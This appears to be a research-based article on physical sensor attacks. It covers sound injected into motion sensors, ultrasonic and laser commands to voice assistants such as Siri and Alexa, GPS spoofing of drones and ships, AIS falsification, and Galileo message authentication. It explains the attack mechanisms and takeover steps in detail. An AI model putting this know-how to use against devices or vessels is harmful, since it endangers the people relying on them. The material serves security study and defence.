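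To demonstrate their precision, the team made the plotted readings of motionless chips spell "WALNUT". With biasing, they could sustain this for only a second or two on chips with built-in converters, which sampled at slightly irregular intervals. On two chips connected to a separate converter with more regular timing, it lasted for tens of seconds, so the more accurate converter made biasing easier to sustain. Output control did not depend on the converter's timing.

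A phone's case only slightly shifted the resonant frequency of the accelerometer inside. In one demonstration, researchers used a phone app that controls a toy car when the user tilts the phone. They played a sound file through the phone's own speaker, and the car drove forward, stopped and reversed while the phone stayed still. Phones normally prevent one app from interfering with another, but here sound from a music player travelled through the air and the case and changed another app's input.

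### A fitness tracker that counts steps nobody took

In the other demonstration, the sensor's owner gains from the false reading. Some companies reward people for the steps their fitness trackers record. Trippel and colleagues linked a Fitbit One to an account with one such company, Higi, and played a tone at the tracker for about 40 minutes. The tracker recorded 2,100 steps without moving and earned 21 reward points. A $5 speaker was enough. The researchers did not claim any rewards, and they informed the manufacturers.

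This was also the simplest attack in the paper. The team did not have to steady or shape the false readings, because a pedometer responds to readings that rise and fall, and resonance produces plenty of those.

Here the wearer is the operator and the rewards company is the verifier. The tracker's software correctly counted readings that looked like walking. If the tracker had signed its count and attested to its software, both checks would have passed. The count was also plausible, since it averaged about 52 steps a minute, which could be someone moving around a kitchen.

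The wearer can put the speaker right beside the tracker, use audible sound, and watch the step count rise on the display. The wearer could also fake steps by tying the tracker to a dog, which is the equivalent of the chilled box in the warehouse. A microphone in the tracker might detect the tone, but it would not help against this second method.

### What the proposed defenses can protect

Trippel and colleagues suggested several changes to the hardware. An amplifier with a wider range would not clip, and a filter in front of it could remove the resonant vibration. A stricter filter before the converter would prevent aliasing. Stiffer springs would raise the resonant frequency *f*₀ but make the sensor less sensitive. An acceleration *a* produces a displacement *x* = *a*/(2π*f*₀)², so doubling the resonant frequency cuts the movement to a quarter. Foam also works, but small devices have little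 room for it. After the vulnerability became public, one manufacturer advised its customers to fix the circuit board more firmly near the sensor and to separate it mechanically from any speaker.

For devices already in use, the team proposed two changes to the software that controls sampling. In the first, called 180° out-of-phase sampling, the converter takes two samples half a resonant cycle apart. If the true acceleration is *s* and the sound adds *A* cos θ to the first sample, it adds *A* cos(θ + π) = −*A* cos θ to the second, so their average is *s*. True acceleration hardly changes in that time, so averaging barely affects it. In the second, the software delays each sample by a random fraction of a cycle. The sound then adds a positive amount as often as a negative one, so a running average removes most of its effect.

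The team used sound to inject a false square wave into two accelerometers, and both methods greatly weakened it. Neither method works against output control, because clipping in the amplifier produces a steady offset voltage before the converter takes its first sample, and averaging doesn't remove a steady offset.

The methods also require software that controls exactly when the converter takes each sample. This is possible with an analog accelerometer connected to a separate converter, but usually not with a digital one with a built-in converter. Of the 17 models that were vulnerable to at least one of the attacks, only two were analog, and the team used those two for the test. A software update would therefore have protected few of the chips in the study, although manufacturers could build the same idea into new ones. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lists changes to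 sampling among the remedies that need modified hardware.

### Keeping control of a sensor inside a product

*WALNUT* mostly tested bare chips whose readings the researchers could see. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Injected and Delivered*, attacked sensors inside finished products and found that a constant bias was harder to sustain in them because the converter's clock drifts. With a 20,000-hertz tone and a gyroscope that takes 200 samples a second, a 0.01-hertz change in the sampling rate turns the constant false reading produced by aliasing into a 1-hertz wave.

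This wave causes little lasting error in a device that works out its direction by adding up gyroscope readings, because it swings equally far both ways, so the false turns cancel out. Tu and colleagues found two ways to prevent the canceling. They could weaken the sound during the half of each wave that pointed the wrong way, or slightly change its pitch so that the wave reversed before reaching that half. In theory, the first method gives an average false rotation of 1/π (32%) of the peak and the second gives 2/π (64%). In tests on two phones, they measured 15% and 58%. The first phone, an iPhone 5, recorded 1,008° of rotation, nearly three full turns, in about 25 seconds while lying still.

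The team tested 25 products, including self-balancing scooters, camera stabilizers, virtual reality headsets and phones. Sound affected 23 of them. The team could steer 17 in a direction of their choice, had slight control over two and could only disrupt the other four. All six phones were among the 17, including the iPhone 5S, which Son and colleagues had expected to be safe. Sound had some effect on it from up to 5.6 meters away. The maximum distance for any product was 7.8 meters, but for several it was less than a meter, and the team estimated that an attacker would have to be two or three times closer to control a product. They tested the scooters with the wheels off the ground and without a rider, whose movements could have counteracted the attack.

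Without access to the sensor's readings, Tu and colleagues had to watch how the product moved and adjust the sound by hand, which took 10 to 60 seconds before an attack could begin. They then automated the attack with an app on an Android phone, where any app could read the gyroscope without permission. The app used those readings to adjust an ultrasonic tone from the phone's own speaker. In Google Maps, the displayed direction turned through more than a full circle in 32 seconds and then back again. The researchers therefore recommended restricting access to live motion readings and encrypting them in transit. These measures make sense against outsiders, but operators can usually see their own sensor's output.

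Some of the false directions remained after the sound stopped. A power screwdriver that sets its speed from the angle of the user's wrist had no way to correct the false angle, so it kept turning at the speed that angle had set after the researchers switched the speaker off. The camera stabilizers gradually corrected false tilts by using their accelerometers to find which way was down. Accelerometers can't correct a false compass direction this way, because turning left or right on level ground doesn't change which way is down.

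Steering a moving vehicle would be harder than these demonstrations suggest. Gao and colleagues (2022) point out that sound aimed at one axis of a motion sensor also affects the others, so an attacker trying to turn a drone left may tip it over instead. An attacker who only wants a false entry in a parked vehicle's log does not have this problem.

### Whether newer motion sensors are still vulnerable

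Tu and colleagues doubted that the sampling changes in *WALNUT* suited gyroscopes. Random delays and averaging make each reading slightly less accurate, and in navigation these errors add up over time. They suggested varying the sampling rate instead, so that an attacker can't predict the frequency of the false signal, but did not test this. They also noted that many sensors were vulnerable despite having a filter before the converter, perhaps because the filter let through too wide a range of frequencies. Digital filters don't help, because aliasing has already made the false signal look like a slow, ordinary one by the time it reaches them.

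There is more evidence for physical damping. Tu and colleagues cite tests on seven gyroscope models in which surrounding the sensor with 12 millimeters of fine metallic cloth, a layer thicker than most phones, reduced the disturbance by 65%, and by up to 90% in some cases. More recently, Jeong and colleagues set out to recover the true readings of both gyroscopes and accelerometers during an attack. Earlier work had done this only partially, and only for gyroscopes.

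The counts of vulnerable models given here all come from chips on sale by 2018. Similar surveys of current chips are scarce, so the share that is vulnerable today could be higher or lower. But in their 2025 survey, Xiao and colleagues still describe resonance as inherent to MEMS motion sensors. They examined whether feedback control, combining several sensors, or software that interprets a whole scene protects modern systems, and concluded that none of them fully does. The trade-off between stiffness and sensitivity also remains. A verifier who relies on a motion sensor should probably assume that sound can affect it unless the manufacturer has published tests showing otherwise.

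### Voice commands in ultrasound

Ultrasound can also deceive a microphone. In a MEMS microphone, a thin membrane bends with the changing air pressure and forms a capacitor with a fixed plate. A filter removes most frequencies above 20,000 hertz, so the device should not pick up ultrasound. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) got around the filter by putting a spoken command on an ultrasonic carrier. The microphone does not respond in exact proportion to pressure, and this nonlinearity recovers the speech before the signal reaches the filter. The team found a recovered tone in the signal before it reached any separate amplifier, so the microphone itself was at least partly responsible for the recovery.

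The device picks up a voice that people nearby can't hear. The attacks worked on seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa, across 16 device models. They made an iPhone start a video call, switched a phone to airplane mode and changed the destination in an Audi's navigation system.

According to *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues, 2020), the early ultrasonic attacks worked only at distances between 2 and 175 centimeters. Turning up the power did not help much, because the attacker's speaker is also nonlinear and begins to play the command audibly. Another group spread the signal across 61 speakers and reached 7.6 meters. Later attacks reached about 20 meters, as mentioned in the previous section.

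Zhang and colleagues showed that a trained classifier could distinguish recovered speech from ordinary speech, which suggests that a device could check for injected speech before acting on a command. Such a check would also matter for signed recordings, because a recorder that signs its audio would sign the injected words along with everything else. Its owner could then insert into the recording of a meeting a remark that nobody present said or heard.

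### Laser light that a microphone registers as sound

Sugawara and colleagues found that MEMS microphones also respond to light. They varied a laser's brightness to match a sound wave and aimed it at the opening of a microphone, which produced the same electrical signal as if it had picked up the sound. A 5-milliwatt beam, about as strong as an ordinary laser pointer, could control many smart speakers, while phones and tablets needed about 60 milliwatts.

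Light travels much farther than ultrasound and passes through windows. The team sent commands down a 110-meter corridor, the longest distance they could safely use. At that distance, only a Google Home and a first-generation Amazon Echo responded to a 5-milliwatt laser. Hackster's *Researchers Use Laser Light Commands to Hack Smart Devices* reported that most speakers responded at 50 meters, iPhones at 10 and Android phones at 5. The team also controlled a Google Home through a window from another building about 75 meters away.

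The accounts connected to the device determined what an intruder could do next. Sugawara and colleagues used injected commands to unlock front doors, open garage doors and start cars. Many of the systems did not check who was speaking, and some that asked for a PIN allowed unlimited guesses. The attacker needs a clear line of sight and careful aim. A curtain would stop the attack, but an operator who owns the microphone can leave the curtain open.

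The *Light Commands* researchers did not at first know why a microphone responds to light. Their 2020 slides for the Black Hat security conference listed two possible explanations. One is a photoelectric effect on the microphone's chip. Light frees electric charges in silicon, as it does in a solar cell, so a flickering beam could produce a flickering voltage without moving anything. The other is a photoacoustic effect on the membrane, in which the light heats the material and makes it move. Xiao and colleagues adopted the second explanation and described the attack as a chain in which light becomes heat, then motion, then a voltage. In a later summary, the *Light Commands* researchers reported preliminary evidence from their own experiments that several photoelectric and photoacoustic effects act together. They also reported successful attacks on more than 17 voice-controlled systems.

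Which fix would work depends on why the microphone responds to light. An opaque coating over the chip should block the photoelectric effect, but it wouldn't stop light from heating the membrane. Protecting the membrane means redesigning the opening to let in sound but not light, which is awkward because both normally enter through the same hole. The Black Hat slides listed new designs for microphones and their openings as future research. They also listed comparing the signals from several microphones, since a narrow beam hits one opening while a real voice reaches them all.

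## Counterfeit satellite signals against ships and drones

Unlike the laser and ultrasound attacks on microphones, spoofing a satellite navigation receiver does not require a flaw in the device's design. Such spoofing is now common outside the laboratory, especially at sea. The best-known target is the American Global Positioning System (GPS), one of several global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) that all work on the same principle.

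### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite broadcasts a coded signal that carries the time of transmission and the satellite's position. The receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get the distance. A signal from 20,000 kilometers up takes about 67 milliseconds to arrive. Light travels 300 meters in a microsecond, so a timing error of one microsecond causes a distance error of 300 meters.

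The satellites carry atomic clocks, but most receivers have a cheap quartz clock that can easily be wrong by more than a microsecond. The measured distance therefore includes the receiver's clock error, and engineers call it a pseudorange. If satellite *i* is at (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ), its pseudorange is

*ρ*ᵢ = √((*x* − *x*ᵢ)² + (*y* − *y*ᵢ)² + (*z* − *z*ᵢ)²) + *cb*

where *x*, *y* and *z* give the receiver's position and *b* is the amount by which its clock is fast. (This leaves out small errors from the atmosphere and from noise.) There are four unknowns, so the receiver needs signals from at least four satellites. Solving the equations gives it the time as well as the position.

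The term *cb* is the same for every satellite. If every signal arrived a microsecond late, the receiver would change its estimate of *b* but not its estimate of position. To change the position, an attacker has to shift the signals relative to one another. To make a ship appear 300 meters east of where it is, the attacker must make the signal from a satellite low in the east arrive one microsecond early, the signal from one low in the west one microsecond late, and the signal from one directly overhead about on time. The receiver then computes the false position even though it solves its equations correctly.

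The equation also explains why ships many kilometers apart can appear at the same position on ship-tracking maps. A spoofer usually sends all its imitation signals from a single antenna, so they all reach a given ship with the same extra delay, which goes into *b*. Every receiver that follows the counterfeit therefore computes the same position.

### Taking over a receiver

Satellite signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, add that the civilian ones are unencrypted, unauthenticated and described in public documents, whereas the military ones are unpredictable by design. (Satellite operators can also sign civilian signals, which the next section covers.)

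A receiver follows a satellite by generating its own copy of the satellite's code and continually adjusting the copy to match the incoming signal. In a careful takeover, the counterfeit starts out aligned with the genuine signal, so the receiver's copy matches both. Once the counterfeit is stronger, the receiver tracks it instead. The attacker can then gradually shift the counterfeit's timing, drawing the receiver's copy away from the true signal without any break in tracking.

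Jamming is much simpler than spoofing. The attacker transmits noise that drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver can't compute a position. This usually sets off an alarm on the bridge, and it leaves a gap in any signed record that a verifier can see and ask about. Spoofing instead leaves a complete record with valid signatures. News reports often call both jamming, even when the ships are broadcasting false positions.

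Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, built the first publicly acknowledged civilian GPS spoofer in 2008. According to Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, military officials at first dismissed the threat as manageable. Humphreys dates the first spoofing observed outside research to 2016, when Russia began using it around places Vladimir Putin visited, probably to defend against drones.

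### Iran's claim and the 2012 drone test

In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170 surveillance drone that it had captured almost undamaged. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had cut the drone's radio link to its operators and then spoofed its GPS, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it near its base in Afghanistan (*Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*). A senior US official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous". Other officials blamed a malfunction but could not explain how the drone came down intact.

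Nobody has settled the matter publicly. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) called Iran's account highly questionable, since a CIA drone should have been using the encrypted military signals. It also reported other experts' conjecture that spoofing might have worked if Iran jammed the military signals and the drone's designers had programmed it to fall back on civilian ones. There is no public evidence for either condition.

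The Texas team tried to answer the easier question of whether anyone could do this to a civilian drone. In June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, they took a small helicopter drone of a type police forces used to the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The drone hovered about 18 meters above the ground, and the spoofer was on a hilltop 620 meters away. After taking over the receiver, the team made it report that the drone was drifting. The autopilot corrected for this false drift by flying the drone in the opposite direction.

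The most dramatic trials targeted the drone's altitude. The drone took its height from an altimeter, not GPS, but its software still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height. When the spoofed receiver showed the drone rising, the autopilot made it descend, and a safety pilot stood by to take over. The independent altimeter did not protect the drone because the software combined its readings with those of the spoofed receiver.

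Shepard and colleagues concluded that it is easy to crash a drone this way but hard to steer it, because the attacker has to know the drone's true position to within meters and predict how the autopilot will react. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) described the target as an unprotected drone in ideal conditions. The test therefore showed that a takeover was possible, but gave little evidence of how often one would succeed against a drone in ordinary use. UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* noted that the Iranian incident had underscored the fear of such attacks without confirming it.

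Shepard and colleagues estimated at the time that more than 100 academic researchers worldwide could build a comparable spoofer within a year. They warned that a cheap signal simulator, though much less subtle, would be enough to disrupt a drone.

### The 2013 yacht test

A year later, Humphreys's team ran a subtler experiment on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-meter superyacht, with the captain's cooperation. The yacht was sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. About 30 miles off Italy, the team used a spoofer on the upper deck to take over the ship's GPS receivers.

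The team controlled only the position shown on the bridge's electronic chart, not the rudder or the autopilot. They made that position drift slowly sideways, as if an ocean current were pushing the ship. The captain was keeping to a corridor 200 meters either side of the planned line, so each time the chart showed the ship straying, the crew steered back. Each correction took the real ship farther off course, until it was on a parallel track hundreds of meters away. The chart showed a straight line even though the ship's wake was visibly curved, and UT Austin reported that no alarm sounded.

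The drift was hard to notice because a real current would have produced the same readings on most of the bridge's instruments. A gyrocompass measures the ship's heading, and a speed log measures its speed through the water. A current changes neither, since it carries the water and the ship together. Navigators normally work out the current by comparing these instruments with GPS, so they would have recorded the false drift in the logbook as an ordinary current.

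Bhatti and Humphreys also developed a software check that compares GPS with dead reckoning, the position calculated from heading and speed. They ran it afterwards on data from the voyage. It missed the slow first stage, which moved the ship 200 meters. The second stage was four times as fast and deliberately obvious. Whether the check caught it before the ship was 700 meters off depended on when the check happened to run: four out of five possible schedules would have done so. (The ship's speed log was broken, so the calculation assumed a constant speed.)

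They found that such a check generally works in the open ocean but fails near land. When limited to one false alarm a month, it will almost certainly catch an attack before the ship is 7 kilometers off course. But a worst-case attack has a better than 90% chance of moving the ship 400 meters undetected, which near a harbor can be enough to take it out of a channel and onto a reef.

Ships usually carry a second GPS receiver in case of equipment failure, but a counterfeit signal takes over both. Bhatti and Humphreys draw this distinction when they write that "fraud is different from faults." An equipment failure put the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* aground near Nantucket in 1995. The cable to its GPS antenna had come loose, the system silently switched to dead reckoning, and the crew trusted the displayed position until it was 31 kilometers wrong.

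The counterfeit signal in the experiment came from the ship's own deck. A shipowner who wanted a false record could do the same with a cooperative crew, and would not need the signal to change the ship's course.

### How a false position spreads

Large ships must carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transponder that broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed to everyone nearby. Shore stations and satellites also pick up these broadcasts, and tracking companies sell the combined data to traders, insurers and governments. The position normally comes from the ship's GPS receiver.

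An AIS track can be false for two reasons. In regional interference, someone transmits counterfeit satellite signals over an area, and each ship there broadcasts the wrong position its receiver computed. In self-spoofing, the ship's own operator falsifies the broadcast. The false messages can look identical. The best way to tell the two apart is to check nearby ships, because regional interference affects many unrelated ships at once rather than just one.

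### A search through 367,000 ships' tracks

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology used this difference to make the first global measurement of regional spoofing at sea (*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, 2026). They analyzed AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Most of the data came from Spire Global, which collects AIS broadcasts by satellite.

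The first stage looks at each ship alone. Ships are heavy and change speed slowly, so a simple model predicts the next position well:

predicted position = last estimated position + estimated velocity × time elapsed

A Kalman filter, a standard technique, makes this prediction, compares it with the next AIS report, and combines the two into a new estimate. A container ship at 20 knots, for example, should move about 1.2 kilometers in two minutes. The software restarts the filter after any gap of more than seven minutes between reports, because the prediction gets worse the longer it runs without a new one.

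A report counts as a violation if its position is more than 5 kilometers from the predicted one, if its speed exceeds 60 knots, or if its position is on land. The distance and speed limits are loose, since ordinary GPS errors amount to a few hundred meters at most, container ships are designed for about 19 to 25 knots, and fast patrol boats reach 45. The software records an episode only when at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window are violations, and the episode ends only after two hours without a violation.

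The second stage compares episodes across ships. For each episode, the software draws a line from the last good position before it to the first good position after it. If lines from different ships cross close together, the same interference probably affected those ships. The team grouped crossings within 50 kilometers of one another, about as far as a transmitter on the coast can reach before the curve of the Earth blocks it. The software sets aside ships whose episodes overlap with no other ship's, because they were probably faking their own positions or had faulty transponders.

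The first stage found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships. The median episode lasted 40 minutes. The second stage found 31 persistent hotspots, which the team graded by the strength of the evidence.

| Grade | Hotspots | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Corroborated by outside reports | 13 | East Asian seas (6), Black Sea (4), Red Sea, Gaza coast, Strait of Hormuz |
| Newly identified, with a distinctive pattern | 9 | North Sea and Baltic (5), Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands, Caspian Sea |
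| Suggestive only | 9 | Rivers in China and Russia (7), Celtic Sea, Adriatic |

The team says there is strong evidence of spoofing at the 22 hotspots in the first two grades. The Black Sea was the worst affected, with at least 902 ships. Many of them, including a cruise ship off Sochi, appeared to sail in circles. Off Gaza, dozens of ships appeared at the same moment at an airport in Jordan, as would be expected if a single antenna had captured all their receivers. These bursts coincided with escalations in the fighting, and the ships were probably affected by spoofing meant to defend against drones and missiles.

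### How reliable the hotspots are

Nobody has an independent record of where all these ships were, so the team could not calculate how often the method raises false alarms or misses real spoofing. The conference's reviewers listed this as a concern when they accepted the paper. The team used indirect checks instead. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the software never flagged more than 1% of ships. A typical hotspot involved ships from 30 flag states, which makes a conspiracy among their owners unlikely. All 31 hotspots remained when the team varied the 5-kilometer limit between 2 and 10 kilometers. Requiring 90% violations for an episode instead of 70% left only 17, and most of the hotspots that disappeared had few ships.

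Two of the hotspots also appear in public data from the US and Danish governments. One was in the Gulf of Mexico, where almost 200 ships appeared to jump at the same time on December 31, 2024. The jumps were either due north and south or due east and west, and some covered thousands of kilometers. The team considers a coastal or airborne spoofer the best explanation, but that seems less certain than the rest of the paper. A data error that corrupted only latitudes or only longitudes would produce jumps in the same directions, although the matching US data makes this less likely. The number of ships also depends heavily on the definition. It is 13 under the strict rule for episodes and 1,196 if a single implausible report is enough.

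The figure of 22 also involves some judgment. The team graded hotspots mostly by region. It graded one off Norway as strong evidence and the two in the Celtic Sea and the Adriatic as only suggestive, although it described all three as having an irregular pattern and a single short burst of activity. The evidence for the 13 corroborated hotspots is stronger.

Raymaker and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, because the method ignores small shifts, short episodes and attacks on single ships. It would have missed the 2013 yacht test, which involved only one ship and moved it less than a kilometer. The method is good at finding crude spoofing over a wide area, which is often a side effect of air defense, but it would not find a careful attacker who wanted to run one ship aground.

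### The Red Sea and the *MSC Antonia*

In May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea off Jeddah and stayed there for more than five weeks. Before the grounding, its AIS track had jumped onto a perfectly straight false line, and investigators in the trade press blamed GPS spoofing.

Raymaker and colleagues found the same pattern in their older data. On January 21, 2025, about four months before the grounding (the paper says five), the reported position of the bulk carrier *Charmous* jumped onto a straight line near Port Sudan. The positions of at least 11 other ships nearby did the same at overlapping times. These false tracks matched the latitude of the *MSC Antonia*'s to five decimal places of a degree, or about a meter. A match this close is hard to explain by chance and suggests that the same source was still operating four months later, or that someone had switched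 it back on with the same settings.

The team argues that continuous monitoring could have warned ships about the area, and this seems right for the Red Sea. It is harder to say how useful such warnings would be in general, because the team already knew about the grounding when they looked. A fair test would publish the warnings first and then count how many hotspots led to accidents.

### The Strait of Hormuz before and during the 2026 war

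The study also found sustained interference in the hotspot it labels the Strait of Hormuz, more than a year before the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. The hotspot's center is near Abu Dhabi, over 200 kilometers from the strait, so the finding is better evidence about the southern Gulf than about the strait. The ship-tracking company Windward also recorded interference before the war, counting an average of 972 affected ships a day in the area in mid-June 2025, during an earlier round of fighting.

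The war began on February 28, 2026. Windward's *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf* reported nearly 1,100 affected ships within 24 hours and more than 1,650 on March 7. Al-Monitor (2026) quoted an analyst at Kpler, another tracking company, who estimated about 1,000, or half the ships in the area. Both companies sell this data and may have counted different things, but their figures are similar in scale. Insurance Journal's *Ship Clusters and Speeding Tankers Point to Hormuz Jamming* (2026) described at least a dozen false clusters, some with more than 200 ships and some with ships apparently moving at over 100 knots.

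When a spoofed signal shows a ship circling an airport, an experienced crew soon notices the error and can steer by radar and by eye. Humphreys told Scientific American that the false positions of other ships are a greater danger. Each ship's AIS broadcasts its false location, so a captain looking at the chart can't tell where the other tankers are or what they are about to do. Many ships also have receivers that are about 15 years out of date and use only one satellite system on one frequency. A modern tablet might do better, but an insurer might refuse to pay after a collision if the crew had relied on equipment the insurer had not approved.

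Traffic through the Strait of Hormuz fell from 120 crossings on February 26 to five on March 4, according to Windward figures in Defense Mirror's *Ship Clusters Appear near Strait of Hormuz*. Spoofing accounted for only a small part of the drop, which Bloomberg Government's *GPS Jamming Floods Strait of Hormuz, Adding to the Fog of War* (2026) attributed mainly to missile and drone attacks on tankers.

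It is also unclear who was responsible for each episode. In March, Humphreys was "quite certain" that Iran was doing the spoofing. In May, about 120 ships appeared in a circle inland of Abu Dhabi. An analyst in Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) thought the Emirates and other Gulf states had probably caused this while defending themselves against Iranian missiles. AIS data can't settle who was responsible, because it includes the position a receiver computed but no information about the signal that produced it.

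Interference had eased by late June, according to UNN's *Трафік через Ормузьку протоку неухильно зростає, а GPS-перешкод стає менше* (2026), but it returned. In November, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reported that it was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

### California and the official response

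Interference can also come from a friendly government in peacetime. Late on January 29, 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported losing GPS. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, found position jumps in the AIS tracks of at least seven vessels, including a container ship whose speed briefly appeared to exceed 100 knots. Another ship's AIS went silent for almost an hour. Aircraft and ground stations also recorded problems across an area more than 100 miles wide.

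The port's safety committee recorded GPS testing as the likely cause, and Haley and Goward think it was a scheduled test at the Point Mugu Sea Range. The US Coast Guard announces such tests in advance, but many crews may not have known about this one. All the ships reached port safely.

If the California test involved only jamming, then jamming can also make positions jump, contrary to the Georgia Tech study's assumption that it produces gaps and not false tracks. The worst jumps lasted only a few minutes, however, so the study's 30-minute rule would have excluded them.

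Governments have mostly responded by telling ships to prepare to operate without GPS. Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026) reported that Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency issued guidance on October 1 urging shipowners and ports to review their backup arrangements. Earlier government research had estimated that a seven-day loss of satellite navigation would cost the British maritime sector £1.5 billion, mostly in the ports. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) noted that Britain also wants the International Maritime Organization to approve eLoran, which uses transmitters on land, as a source for ships' navigation systems. RNTF, whose president is Goward, campaigns for backups of this kind. The United States shut down Loran-C, the older version of eLoran, in 2010.

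### Ships that falsify their own position

Some operators falsify their own ships' positions. Raymaker and colleagues compared their list of suspicious ships with American, European and British sanctions lists, and found between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that were probably self-spoofing, depending on how strict the definition was. One was the *Hyperion*, a tanker that carried Russian oil. Its AIS positions clustered on land near Vladivostok around the time of its voyages to China, while other ships on the same route had normal tracks.

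The *Hyperion* could have switched its transponder off, but insurers and ports treat missing transmissions as a warning sign. A false track keeps the record continuous. It only has to fool people who rely on the data from far away, such as regulators and commodity traders, and not the harbor pilot, who can see the ship. The deception only has to last for the short time that the ship spends near an oil terminal.

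Fortune (2026) reported that on April 21 Windward identified 296 vessels off the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, of which only 74 were transmitting AIS. In wartime, some captains switch off AIS to avoid becoming targets, so the lack of a signal does not by itself show that a ship has something to hide.

A false track does not require a real ship. On November 22, 2026, a large Iranian tanker called the *Khat Shekan*, or "Line Breaker", appeared on tracking sites, and by the next day it had apparently sailed past the American blockade outside the strait. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reported that the tanker had no International Maritime Organization number and no earlier voyages. Analysts concluded that the position was very likely fake and that the ship might not exist.

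### What a signed AIS message would prove

AIS messages carry no proof of who sent them. If every transponder had to sign its messages with its own key, certified by the country where the ship was registered, an outsider could no longer invent a tanker. Outsiders also could not borrow the identity of a scrapped tanker, as smugglers of Iranian oil have done, as long as the registry canceled the keys of scrapped ships. However, if the Iranian government was behind the *Khat Shekan*, as some analysts suspect, the national registry could have certified a key for that ship even though it did not exist.

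Sealing a ship's GPS receiver and transponder in one signing device would stop a crew from falsifying its own position by changing the coordinates between the two. It would not stop a crew that transmits counterfeit satellite signals at its own antenna, as the Texas team did on the yacht, because the device would compute the false position and sign it. The crew could also put the device on another boat.

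Signing position reports does not prevent errors caused by regional interference. If the 1,650 ships in the Gulf on March 7 had signed their reports, they would have broadcast the same false positions with valid signatures, and an insurer looking at one of those records later might trust it more than an unsigned one.

Signatures would still make the comparison between ships more trustworthy, because nobody could easily invent nearby ships to support a false track. But the comparison works only if the nearby ships report their true positions. The *Hyperion* stood out near Vladivostok because the ships around it had normal tracks. In the Gulf in March 2026, it would have been one of more than a thousand ships reporting impossible positions, and its owner could have blamed the interference.

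## Signed satellite signals and the replay problem

A sealed transponder will sign a false position because its receiver can't distinguish a satellite's signal from a good imitation. One remedy is for the satellites to authenticate their messages. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has offered this free since July 24, 2025, as Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA).

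Each satellite sends a timing code and a navigation message, which mainly describes the satellite's orbit and clock error. OSNMA lets a receiver check that the message came from Galileo and that nobody changed it.

### Tags, delayed keys and a signed root

Navigation satellites send data very slowly, which makes it hard to attach a digital signature to every message. The type of signature Galileo uses takes 512 bits, so OSNMA mostly uses 40-bit tags instead. It sends six of these tags every 30 seconds, according to slides published by the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA).

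A tag is a message authentication code, a value computed from the data and a secret key *K*:

tag = MAC(*K*, data)

The same key creates the tag and checks it, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. That rules out giving the key to the public in advance. OSNMA gets around this with a scheme called TESLA (Timed Efficient Stream Loss-tolerant Authentication), which publishes each key only after its tags have gone out:

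1. A satellite sends its data and a tag. The receiver stores both but can't check them yet.
2. About 30 seconds later, the satellites broadcast *K*.
3. The receiver checks that *K* is a genuine Galileo key.
4. It computes MAC(*K*, data) and compares the result with the stored tag.

Before the key is published, a forger has to guess the tag, with about a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right. Afterwards anyone can compute a correct tag, but receivers must reject tags that arrive after the key is published.

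Step 3 uses a one-way function *H*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Galileo chooses a random final key *K*ₙ and works backwards, computing *K*ₙ₋₁ = *H*(*K*ₙ) and so on down to a root key *K*₀. The real function also takes the time as an input. The satellites then broadcast the keys in the opposite order, starting with *K*₁. A receiver that already has *K*₅ accepts *K*₆ if *H*(*K*₆) = *K*₅, and if it missed *K*₆, it can apply *H* twice to *K*₇. A forger who has *K*₅ can't find *K*₆ without reversing *H*.

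Galileo signs the root key with an ordinary digital signature, so a single signature authenticates the whole chain. EUSPA's *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* points out that users have no secret keys to store. A thief who opens a receiver therefore learns nothing that would help forge Galileo's messages.

### A clock that is right to within seconds

The scheme fails if the receiver's clock is too far behind. If it is two minutes behind, for example, an attacker could pick up a newly published key, use it to compute a correct tag for false orbit data, and send the data and tag before the receiver's clock reaches the key's release time. The false data would then pass every check because the receiver would treat the key as still secret.

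The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) allow a total uncertainty of 30 seconds in the receiver's clock, or 15 seconds either way. Receivers with worse clocks can use tags whose keys come five minutes later. If the uncertainty is too large even for those tags, the receiver must not use OSNMA.

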